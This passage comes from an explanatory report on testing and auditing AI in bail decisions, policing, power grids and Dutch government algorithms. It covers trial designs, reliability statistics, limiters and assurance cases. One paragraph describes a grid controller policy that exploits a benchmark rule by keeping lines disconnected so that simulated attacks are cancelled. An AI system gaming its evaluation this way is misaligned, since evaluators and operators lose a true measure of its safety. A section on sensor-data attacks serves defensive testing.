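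The PSA decided no cases alone in the trial, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have produced, consistent with the data. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges without the score set it in 25%. Following every recommendation would have produced significantly more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in wrongful releases. A county that considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release should prefer the judge alone. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

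The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts that the PSA uses. This is weak evidence about current models. It is also weak evidence about what a model could do with a full case file, because Llama 3 did not have the police officer's account of the arrest that the judges had.

### Changed decisions, unchanged outcomes

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), confirms that the score changed decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of people in the group with the score committed a new offence, and 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between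 the groups either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA may have done a poor job of distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk people, since the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Second, bail decisions may rarely have changed people's behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently because of the decision.

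If the second explanation is right, no score could have helped much. In the early data, the PSA changed how often the judge agreed with it by 5.6 percentage points. If 5% of the people whose decisions changed responded to the change, outcomes would differ in fewer than 0.3% of all cases. Detecting that would take some 400,000 cases in each group. The Dane County trial enrolled roughly 4,700 in total, enough to reliably detect a change of about 4 percentage points. It can therefore rule out only a large effect, although Griffin and colleagues write that the PSA "simply had no effect".

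The trial's design could also have affected the results. The same judges saw scores in half their cases and may have applied the PSA's logic to the other half, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The lawyers on both sides also saw the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, but a defence lawyer could have told a client about a high score and urged them to turn up in court.

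During the trial, the county changed the timing of first hearings so that defendants saw a court official sooner, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. In a before-and-after study, that change could have looked like an effect of the PSA. The trial avoided this common problem because the change applied to both groups.

### Kentucky, where the effect faded

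Kentucky had no such comparison group when it made judges across the state consult a bail score in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), which draws on a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

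In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the Kentucky study, Stevenson criticises the lack of evidence on how such scores affect jail numbers, crime and racial disparities. Her study cannot separate the score's effect from that of other changes in Kentucky, but it covers several years. A six-month trial might have recorded the initial rise and missed the decline.

In Virginia, similarly, a score identified convicted people whom judges could safely divert from prison or jail, but the median judge diverted only about 40% of those recommended for diversion, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). A brief summarised in the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) concludes that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration in either state. *Man and machine*, the 2026 review of AI and judicial decisions, finds at most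 modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

How a court presents a score may matter as much as the score. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the risk predictions judges received stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. The new recommendations alone changed judges' decisions. A trial therefore tests a particular combination of score, wording and rules, and a court that later changes the wording may get a different result.

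### Crime maps and a list of people

The best-known policing trials tested products that the police forces involved no longer use, but the trial designs are still instructive. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of forecasting software in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately marked boxes 150 metres square where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from cars. A random draw then decided which set officers would patrol. The two maps had the same format, and officers did not know whether the software or the analyst had made theirs.

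The software predicted crime better than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes on days when officers followed the analyst's map, and the analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on days when officers followed the software's. Each map was in effect running in shadow mode on the days it was measured.

Mohler and colleagues also report that patrols using the software's map reduced crime by 7.4%. This figure comes from a statistical model of how crime varied with patrol time, and compares an average amount of patrol in the software's boxes with no patrol. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, wrongly presents it as a reduction compared with patrols based on the analysts' maps.

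The trial randomized which map officers used but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they would have had less on days with many burglaries, so low patrol time and high crime could go together even if the patrols deterred nobody. The estimated reduction is also large for boxes that contained only about 4% of crime on the days officers patrolled them, so most of it would have had to happen outside the boxes. That is possible if offenders who see a patrol stay away for hours, as Mohler and colleagues suggest, but the trial did not test this.

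The crime totals in the paper allow a comparison that does rest on the random draw.

| Division | Crimes per day with the software's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Crime was about 1% lower on days when the software was used, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% lower to 5% higher. The trial therefore shows that the software predicted crime better than the analysts but not that it reduced crime more. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, and three others sat on its advisory board.

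In Shreveport, the police randomly assigned districts to use forecasts of property crime or to carry on as usual. The research institute RAND evaluated the trial in 2014 and found no statistically significant reduction in property crime (The Journalist's Resource, *The effectiveness of predictive policing*). It gave three possible reasons: the trial was too small, commanders did not carry out the plan consistently, or the idea itself did not work. A police chief can't determine from a null result in such a trial which of these to fix.

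A later randomised trial in Philadelphia had a similar difficulty. Property crime fell where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but there were so few crimes in such small areas and short periods that the fall could have been due to chance. Researchers can count crime across whole districts to get larger numbers, but a small effect in a few predicted areas is hard to detect among all the other crimes.

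In 2013 the Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to shoot someone or be shot, and passed their names to local commanders. In a 2016 study, RAND researchers compared them with similar people who were not on the list. They found that those listed were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list as a source of suspects.

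This study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in ways the records did not show. It still showed that commanders received names without clear instructions on how to prevent violence, and that the main visible result was more arrests. No accuracy test could have found this problem. Chicago stopped using the model in 2019.

The Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia trials do not settle whether crime forecasts reduce crime, and the Chicago study gives no sign that putting people on a list protected them. The Cambridge researchers who studied facial recognition deployments in Essex also found no noticeable effect on crime. A police force that claims such a system reduced crime should therefore be able to name its comparison group.

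### Does human oversight correct errors?

Users can undermine a system through over-reliance or selective override. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output in a case the user would have got right alone. Selective override means rejecting outputs more readily for some people or situations than for others with the same score. *Judging Risk* examines why judges and other officials so often use risk scores inconsistently.

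The number of overrides does not show whether oversight works. Spanish officers rarely changed VioGén's ratings, which could mean that the ratings were good or that the officers were not checking them. Judges in Dane County often disagreed with the PSA, but their disagreement is useful only if they were right.

An evaluator needs to know how people decide with and without the software's output, and which answers are correct. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases, 200 of which the software gets wrong.

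| | Errors in the 200 cases where the software is wrong | Errors in the 800 cases where it is right | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| People alone | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| People with the software | 100 | 80 | 180 |

People using the software correct half of its errors, and a provider could fairly report that oversight reduces errors from 200 to 180. But people working alone make only 170. The software helps them avoid 40 errors where it is right, and over-reliance leads them to make 50 more where it is wrong. Without the middle row, which shows people working alone, nobody would notice that the software had made decisions worse.

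The errors that remain can be calculated as follows:

errors = wrong outputs × share not corrected + right outputs × share wrongly overridden

When the software is usually right, overriding even a small share of its correct outputs can cancel the benefit of correcting its mistakes. In this example, people override only 10% of the correct outputs, but that adds 80 errors.

Evaluators can plant errors, as in the test of the small-claims tool, when they know the right answers, but in a live trial they often don't. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead looked at cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail. They estimated how often judges gave a signature bond to someone who then stayed out of trouble, and compared judges who saw the recommendation with judges who did not. Seeing it produced no significant improvement, so there was little sign that judges knew which recommendations to reject.

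An evaluator can detect selective override by comparing override rates between groups of people with the same score. In Imai and colleagues' early results, judges who saw the PSA seemed to become more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. The PSA does not use gender, so checking the formula alone would not have revealed this pattern. The evidence is only suggestive, because women made up about a fifth of the cases.

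A trial of this kind would show whether people actually exercise the oversight that the EU AI Act requires providers to make possible. It is worth repeating after a year, when the system is no longer new to them.

### What the EU AI Act allows

A provider that wants to test a high-risk system on real cases before selling it has to follow Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act. Under *Article 60*, it sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved where national law recognises approval by silence. The test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by six more after notifying the authority. Police tests are recorded in a non-public section of the EU's database, so outsiders may not learn that a test took place.

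Article 60 of the EU AI Act originally covered testing only for the uses listed in Annex III. The July 2026 amendment extended it to many regulated products, and the new Article 60a lets member states set up similar testing for products such as trains, cars and aircraft.

The European Commission's *Recital 141*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that testing on real cases needs safeguards because it may affect individuals. Participants must therefore give informed consent. Article 61 requires the provider to tell them the purpose and length of the test, that they may refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, and how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

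The police do not need consent if asking for it would prevent the test, for example when a camera films passers-by. In such cases, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people tested, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards.

### Can a trial under these rules measure real effects?

A field trial can measure some short-term effects. A court could randomly show judges a system's draft or score in half of a few thousand cases where the parties consent, and find out within months whether it changed their decisions. A judge can disregard a score, so this design seems compatible with the rule on reversible outputs. A provider could also run a grid detector alongside the existing alarms and measure how quickly operators respond.

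Longer-term effects are much harder to measure. The Dane County trial enrolled cases for about 30 months and followed each for two years, while Article 60 allows at most 12 months of testing. Researchers might follow outcomes after the test ends, but the police exception requires deletion of the data they would need. A one-year limit could also make a temporary change, such as the one in Kentucky, look permanent.

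If people consent before being randomly assigned to groups, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it applies only to the kind of people who agree. A defendant in custody may also feel unable to refuse a request that appears to come from the court. Knowing about the trial may also change how people behave.

The police exception avoids the consent problem but prevents a police force from learning most of what it would want to know. A face matcher is supposed to lead to stops and arrests. If the test must not negatively affect anyone, the safest reading is that officers cannot act against people based on its alerts. That leaves shadow mode and seeding tests with volunteers, which measure accuracy but not the effect on crime or on the people stopped.

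The rule on reversibility also protects people less than it seems to, because withdrawing a wrong alert does not undo a night someone has already spent in a cell. A test plan should therefore require a check before anyone acts on an output, as well as a way to cancel the output later.

These limits apply before a system goes on sale or into service. After that, a court or police force could introduce the system to its offices in random order, for example half this year and half the next, without relying on Article 60. Data protection law and any required ethical review would still apply. This approach is better for outcomes that take years to appear, but the public body must arrange the comparison before every office has the system.

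### Is it right to randomise in justice?

The strongest objection to these trials is that people in the same position should receive the same treatment. In Dane County, the last digit of a case number affected whether a defendant had to post cash bail. Unlike patients in a drug trial, the defendants had not volunteered, and people can lose their job or home after a few days in jail.

One reason to randomise was that nobody knew whether the score would help. If the county had given it to every judge at once, everyone with a high score would have faced the stricter decisions, and the county would probably never have learned that these decisions brought no measurable benefit.

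Whether a randomized trial is defensible also depends on what it randomizes. The Dane County trial randomized whether a judge received extra information, which the judge was free to ignore. Harvard University's ethics board had approved the experiment. Randomizing who goes to jail would be much harder to defend, because it would replace the judge's reasons with chance.

Randomising advice is justified when experts honestly disagree about its value, a person still decides each case, and independent reviewers can stop the trial if one group does clearly worse. It is not justified when there is already good reason to expect serious harm to one group, so Spain should not withhold protection from women at high risk to test VioGén. It could instead give every woman the protection her risk level requires and randomly offer some an extra measure that is too scarce for everyone, such as more frequent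 contact with a specialist officer.

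## Showing that rare failures in critical infrastructure are rare enough

A randomised trial works when the outcome is common enough to count. Judges set bail thousands of times a year, but a well-run power grid may go for years without a serious outage, so an operator could run a trial for a decade and still not know whether an AI system had made serious outages more likely. Operators often point instead to a long record without failures.

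### What failure-free hours can prove

Suppose an operator wants to show that an AI controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That is 34 years for one installation, or 3.4 years for each of ten installations if they all run the same software in similar conditions.

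Stricter targets are impractical to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli call a system "ultrareliable" only if it fails less than once per 10 million hours, and they class one failure per 100,000 hours as "moderate" reliability.

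Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no view about a system's reliability, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has this chance of running for another *s* hours:

chance of no failure = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

After one year without failure, the chance of a second failure-free year is only 50%, and the chance of ten more is 9%. An observer with good reason to trust the design can be more confident, but most of the extra confidence comes from that reason rather than from the year's record.

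Software updates make this harder, because a fix can introduce a fault more serious than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time. An operator that restarts its count of operating hours after every quarterly update never gets past about 2,190, which supports only a claim of less than one failure in 730 hours, or 12 a year. Restarting is excessive if the update only changes the colours on a screen, but reasonable if the provider has retrained the model, because a small change in the training data can alter the output in cases nobody thought to check.

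For a system that only has to act in an emergency, testing should also be measured in emergencies rather than hours. A grid fault detector that had stopped working altogether would have a perfect record until the next fault, because hours without a fault only test whether it raises false alarms. Testing whether it misses faults requires real ones.

### Faster ways to get evidence

Butler and Finelli found that testing can be practical for a slow system if engineers can test it much faster than it runs in operation. A grid controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 3.6 million decisions in 300,000 hours. If a computer can simulate each one in a tenth of a second, the test takes 100 hours. The result is only as reliable as the simulation, so engineers combine it with other methods.

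| Method | What engineers do | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the AI on a computer model of the grid | The model and its events are realistic | Events that nobody modelled |
| Replay | Feed the AI recordings of past events | Future faults resemble past ones | How the grid would have responded to different actions |
| Hardware in the loop | Connect real equipment to a simulated grid | The simulated grid sends realistic signals | Rare events, because the test runs no faster than real time |
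| Fault injection | Break sensors, connections or programs on purpose | The list of faults is nearly complete | Combinations that nobody tried |
| Attacks on sensor data | Alter readings to mislead the AI | Real attackers have similar access and skill | Better attackers |
| Shadow mode | Run the AI on live data without acting on its output | People's reactions would not change the result | Effects on operators and on the grid |
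| Independent limiter | Let a simple device block dangerous commands | The limiter and the AI do not fail together | Harm within the limits, and missed warnings |

### Simulated grids

The best-known simulations come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions held from 2019 to 2023. Entrants wrote programs that kept a simulated grid running by switching lines, rerouting power within substations and adjusting generators. When a line stayed overloaded too long, the simulator disconnected it. Its power then moved to other lines, which could overload in turn until the grid blacked out.

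*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the 2020 competition. Each program faced 24 week-long scenarios. A program scored 0 if it lasted as long as one that did nothing, 80 if it got through the week, and up to 100 if it also reduced costs. On the track where a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines, the winner averaged 59.26, compared with about 25 for a rule-based program that the organisers supplied.

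The average does not show which scenarios the programs failed. Every program failed to complete the same nine of the 24 scenarios, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high. On a second track, which varied the share of renewable energy, every program failed the same seven scenarios. All seven had renewable shares of 27% or 32%, and the training data went no higher than 30%. An operator planning to add wind farms would learn more from those failures than from the ranking.

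Newer programs do much better, at least on small grids. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained one that kept a 14-substation grid running for an average of 98.43% of a 28-day scenario. With no intervention, the grid ran for 10.5% of it. If the risk of failure is constant, 98.43% corresponds to roughly one blackout in 21,000 hours, about five times the rate in the operator's target. This somewhat overstates typical performance, because the 98.43% averages the best result from each of four training runs. On the other hand, a grid that collapses within three days when left alone is far more fragile than a real one, so the result is not a forecast of how a real grid would perform.

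*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller entered in a 2026 challenge on a larger grid of 118 substations. The controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios, a failure rate of 9% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 14%). These scenarios were also harsh, with an attempted attack on a power line in each region about every 32 hours. The controller picks promising actions by conventional optimisation and simulates each one ten minutes ahead. It uses no learned decision rule, so a buyer should ask whether a learned system does better.

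Krame Kadurha and colleagues also found a way to exploit the benchmark. Its rules cancel an attack on a region if any line that can be attacked there is already out of service. One of their policies therefore keeps a selected line disconnected in each region, which prevents some attacks from starting. On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not stop a storm from damaging others in the region, and it would leave less spare capacity. The researchers acknowledge that the policy depends on this rule. An evaluator who suspects such an exploit can change the rule and run the test again.

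### Recordings, real equipment and live data

Replaying recorded faults is a better test of a detector than of a controller. A detector only gives warnings, so an evaluator can replay a fault and check whether the warning would have come in time. If a controller would have switched a line an hour before a past blackout, the recording cannot show what would have happened next. Catching all of 60 recorded faults shows only that a detector probably misses fewer than 5% of faults, provided its developers did not train it on those recordings.

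Simulations and recordings can both leave out problems with the equipment, such as a message that arrives too late or in the wrong format. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal these problems by connecting a real controller or protective relay to a computer that simulates the grid. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US infrastructure security agency and eight partner agencies, recommends that operators begin on equipment set aside for testing, where simple models allow quick changes. They should then move to more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, before testing on the live system. Since 1,000 hours of testing with real equipment take six weeks, engineers should use that time for the scenarios that caused trouble in simulation.

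The next step is to run the detector in shadow mode. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network, and this arrangement also works for a shadow test. The test measures false alarms quickly, since a detector that gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours will produce about seven in a month, enough for operators to judge whether they could work with it. But if the grid has one fault per 1,000 hours, the same month may contain none, so the test provides almost no information about how often the detector misses faults.

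Experience in real control rooms is still limited. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools that a transmission operator has put into a control room. The tool suggests options and the human operator keeps full control, so its record can show whether the advice is useful but not how safely an AI would run a grid by itself.

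### Broken sensors and hostile data

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) designed tests for an AI that advises operators on overloaded power lines. The tests change the readings the AI receives but leave the simulated grid unchanged.

To imitate ordinary faults, a program occasionally picks one reading. In a fifth of cases it sets the reading to zero, and otherwise it multiplies it by a random factor. The error lasts 30 minutes on average. The evaluator runs the same scenario with and without the errors and compares the results:

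- how often the AI's recommendation changes, and by how much;
- how long the grid survives;
- how much performance drops, and how quickly it recovers;
- how often an error in each particular reading changes the recommendation.

The last measure is useful even if the AI passes the test, because it tells engineers which sensors to duplicate or protect first.

Tjhay and colleagues also designed two attacks. One alters readings at every step to make the AI's best option look worse. The other learns when an attack will do the most damage. Both can alter readings by up to 10%, a limit chosen because earlier research found that the grid's own data checks cannot detect changes of that size.

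Failure rates mean little in tests against attackers. If one combination of readings in a million would fool the AI, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Evaluators should therefore report the smallest change that caused a dangerous recommendation and the access the attacker needed. Tjhay and colleagues assume that attackers can reach the sensor data but not the model or the switching commands, which they expect to be better protected. An operator has to check that assumption on its own network.

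### An independent limiter

An operator can also reduce how reliable the AI has to be by adding a limiter, a simple device that blocks any AI command that would take the equipment outside fixed bounds. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can analyse a system's reliability only if they design it with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways. A limiter fits that description much better than a neural network does.

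Suppose the AI gives a dangerous command less than once in 1,000 hours, and the limiter misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those commands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through less than once in a million hours. Showing both failure rates takes about 3,000 hours (four months) of running the AI without a dangerous command, and about 3,000 tests of the limiter without a miss, which engineers might finish in days. Each result has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90% confidence.

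The calculation depends heavily on the AI and the limiter failing independently. If 1% of the AI's dangerous commands result from a faulty sensor that the limiter also relies on, the limiter will let those through, and the combined rate will rise elevenfold, to slightly more than one in 100,000 hours. Replacing the simple limiter with a second program doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because the same inputs were hard for all of them.

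A limiter also needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping is usually safe for a factory robot, but disconnecting an overloaded power line can start the cascading outage the operator wants to avoid. CISA therefore advises operators to ensure AI-run processes can return to conventional automation or manual control. That works only if staff still know how to run the process, and CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode those skills.

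### Traffic signals and water

Many traffic signals already have a limiter, a separate monitor that switches the junction to a flashing signal if two conflicting directions get green at once. An AI that sets the timings can still do harm within those limits. The AI Act Service Desk points out that a failing traffic control system could cause gridlock or hold up ambulances. A useful test would therefore measure emergency response times and the longest waits, as well as average traffic flow.

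Research on language models in transport rarely goes that far. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, many of them about managing or predicting traffic. Six included some way to make the system more reliable, and two included security measures. Only one contained even a partial assessment of vulnerabilities, and only one a partial risk management system. These figures suggest that a city should not treat a published improvement in traffic flow as evidence of safety. They do not show how well cities test the signals they use, because the studies describe research prototypes.

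In water supply, the Service Desk classes AI pressure sensors and systems that predict sewage overflows into drinking water as high-risk. The pressure sensors are easier to test, because a water company could produce real drops in pressure by opening hydrants at random times. Even if the system detected every drop, the test would not cover slow leaks, which may look quite different in the data. The company cannot create a storm to test an overflow predictor, so it would have to replay past storms and simulate heavier ones.

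### Safety standards and learned components

Engineers had standards for safety-critical electronics long before machine learning became common. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Its main general standard, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. For systems in continuous use, the lowest level requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which would take one installation 34 years to demonstrate. The highest level requires less than one in 100 million hours.

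Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the higher safety integrity levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at the highest level, but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. The standard therefore also relies on careful development, in which engineers list the hazards, write down exactly what each safety function must do, and trace every requirement to the code and to a test.

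Learned components fit this process badly. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a developing fault looks like, which is often why the operator wanted machine learning. Developers supply examples instead, and no line of code corresponds to a particular requirement. Checking that tests have exercised all the code also proves little, because a neural network may run the same calculations on every input. Nor can developers add a safety margin the way bridge builders do by thickening a beam, because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, software has no such simple measure of stress. For example, a learned model may handle a severe fault correctly and fail on a mild one.

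Standards for AI do not yet fill the gap. CISA says that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety standards that industrial control requires. Tjhay and colleagues make a similar criticism of ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on the robustness of neural networks. They say it mainly covers tasks such as classification and does not specify how to measure the properties it defines.

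The practical solution is often to give the safety function to conventional equipment, such as a limiter or relay, and assume the AI may fail at any time. Engineers can then certify that equipment under the existing standard. This does not help if the AI is valuable because it detects faults that nothing else can.

CISA's guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human involved, to record the AI's inputs and outputs, and to set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI. It also advises them to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the numbers to the operator. In its worked example, an AI that predicts generator failures should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but the only requirement for false alarms is that they be "rare" and give operators useful context. An operator should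 set numerical limits for both false alarms and missed failures.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, lists uses of machine learning in grid operation and planning, and describes the technology's ability to improve real-time decisions as proven. Because the paper is a catalogue of applications, an operator planning a test will find CISA's guidance more helpful.

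### An assurance case for a grid detector

No single method can show that a system is safe enough, so an operator needs a way to combine several. One way is an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and lists the findings that would disprove each one.

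Suppose a control room wants to use an anomaly detector. The figures here are invented. The main claim is that, with this version of the detector and the existing alarms and protective relays in place, a fault leads to a dangerous outage less than once in 100,000 hours. The operator can calculate the rate as follows:

dangerous outages per hour = faults per hour × share without a timely response × share of those that other safeguards fail to contain

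If the grid has one fault per 1,000 hours, the claim holds as long as each of the two shares is below 10%. By the rule of three, about 30 successful tests can support each of these limits.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of faults go without a timely response | Operators on a training simulator respond in time to all of 30 recorded faults, with the detector running | The detector misses one fault, or its developers trained it on the recordings |
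| Other safeguards contain at least 90% of the rest | Alarms and relays contain all of 30 simulated faults with the detector switched off | The alarms depend on the same sensor as the detector |
| False alarms do not wear operators down | Six months in shadow mode, with the same rate of false alarms then used in the simulator | Operators respond more slowly to test warnings after some months of use |
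| Bad data cannot silence the detector unnoticed | Fault injection, and attacks that alter readings by up to 10% | A small change to one reading hides a fault and nobody is alerted |
| The results apply to the system in use | A record of the tested version, and a repeat of the tests after every update | The provider retrains the model, or a new wind farm changes the power flows |

This evidence is feasible to collect. Thirty faults at this rate would take about three and a half years of recordings, compared with 34 years of perfect operation. Dividing the claim into parts that engineers can test separately reduces the time needed.

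It also comes from assumptions, and the table shows where they could fail. A single miss in the 30 recorded faults would raise the upper bound for the first share to about 15%, and the main claim would no longer hold. It would be worse if a shared sensor caused half of the detector's misses and the other safeguards failed during each of those misses, because the limit for dangerous outages would then be more than five times too high. The operator should therefore take some of the 30 simulated faults for the second claim from those the detector found hardest.

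The fault rate is uncertain too. Thirty faults in 30,000 hours could come from a true rate about a third higher, so a careful operator would test about 40 recorded faults instead of 30. If the fault rate and the two shares are each estimated with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three estimates hold is at least 85%.

The provider may want to add its track record to the case. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for someone with no other information, the chance that the next product succeeds after *n* successes and no failures is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Eight successes would therefore leave a 10% chance that this detector falls short, and even this figure assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones.

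### Can the argument be trusted?

Critics object that assurance cases are prone to confirmation bias. The people who write them usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. The finished document can be long and persuasive but omit the hazard that matters most. A table of findings that would defeat the case doesn't prevent this if the writers include only findings they don't expect.

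Littlewood and Strigini's mathematics strengthens the objection. An observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million without failing must have believed nearly that much before the test began, so the test contributes very little to the conclusion.

Defenders of written cases can reply that people are just as biased when they approve a system without writing down their reasons. A written case at least lets someone else find the weak step. In the grid example, an outside engineer could ask for the wiring diagram and find the shared sensor in an afternoon. That would be much harder if the provider had only declared the detector safe.

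This reply is convincing only if someone with no stake in approval looks for findings that would defeat the safety argument. The operator should have people outside the project list those findings before testing starts. These people should also choose some of the test faults, keep them secret from the provider, and have the authority to stop the project. The operator should agree in advance which results would make it switch the detector off. The EU AI Act does not require an outside reviewer for most infrastructure systems, so an operator that wants one will usually have to require one in the contract.

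## Audits and what they have found

In an audit, someone outside the team responsible for a system examines the system and its use against stated criteria. An outside engineer who looks for the weak step in a safety argument is doing a small audit. Auditors can examine paperwork, software, outputs or records of real use, and a system may pass one of these examinations and fail another.

### Four kinds of audit

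| Audit of | Access the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and governance | Policies, contracts, risk assessments and interviews with staff | Errors in a system whose paperwork is in order |
| Data and code | The model, its data and the means to run it | What people do with the outputs |
| Outputs, tested from outside | A way to submit test cases or collect real outputs | The cause of an error, and cases nobody tried |
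| Operational records | Logs of outputs and of what followed | Misses nobody reported, and outcomes nobody wrote down |

Access to the formulas mattered in the Dutch inspection of OxRec, the reoffending score, because the formulas for suspects and convicted people had been swapped since 2018 (DutchNews.nl, 2026). An auditor who read only the documents could have found a validation study and a clear description of the tool, and passed it. ProPublica audited COMPAS from outside, without needing the developer's cooperation.

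### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all its basic requirements. All three were technically simple. One matches number plates to addresses so that traffic fines reach the right person. Three others failed mainly because the organisations could not show who was able to open or change the algorithm. The last three, used by the police, the migration department and the office that handles passport photos, failed several requirements.

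*Algoritmes getoetst*, by the Dutch Algemene Rekenkamer, was mostly an audit of documents and governance. The auditors asked each organisation to show, with documents, how it controlled a list of risks. At least two auditors judged each control, and an algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point. Six of the nine algorithms failed, but the auditors had chosen ones they expected to be risky, so this is not an estimate for the whole government.

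The police algorithm was the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which forecast where and when crime was likely. The auditors found that the police did not check it for bias, had not assessed its effect on privacy, and had collected data on nationality that the system did not use. The auditors warned that heavy policing of some districts in the past could distort the forecasts, but did not test whether it had.

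The justice minister replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022), the record of the Dutch lower house, that the auditors had applied general privacy law instead of the separate law on police data, under which the police believed no privacy assessment was necessary. She also said that CAS relied mainly on crimes reported by the public, to avoid the feedback that arises when software learns from police patrols. The first objection weakens the privacy finding, but neither justifies the lack of a bias check. The minister acknowledged that the public's reports could also be biased.

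She also correctly pointed out that the auditors had examined the controls around CAS but had not evaluated the system itself, so nobody could learn from the audit whether the forecasts were accurate.

The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025, after ten years, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. In March 2026, a later minister told parliament that it had helped some local teams but that its exact operational value was unclear (the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026)). The police had concluded that fixing its shortcomings was not worth the effort. They had started their own programme of quality checks about 18 months before reaching that conclusion, so the 2022 audit may have contributed but was not the only cause.

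Journalists got a quicker result by investigating another Dutch police tool, which scored people's risk of violence. The police withdrew it in 2023 and promised to review all their algorithms, according to NL Times (2023).

Auditors also need to know which systems exist. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 organisations reported using or having used. Only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register, and the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them.

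### Gunshot detectors in Chicago and New York

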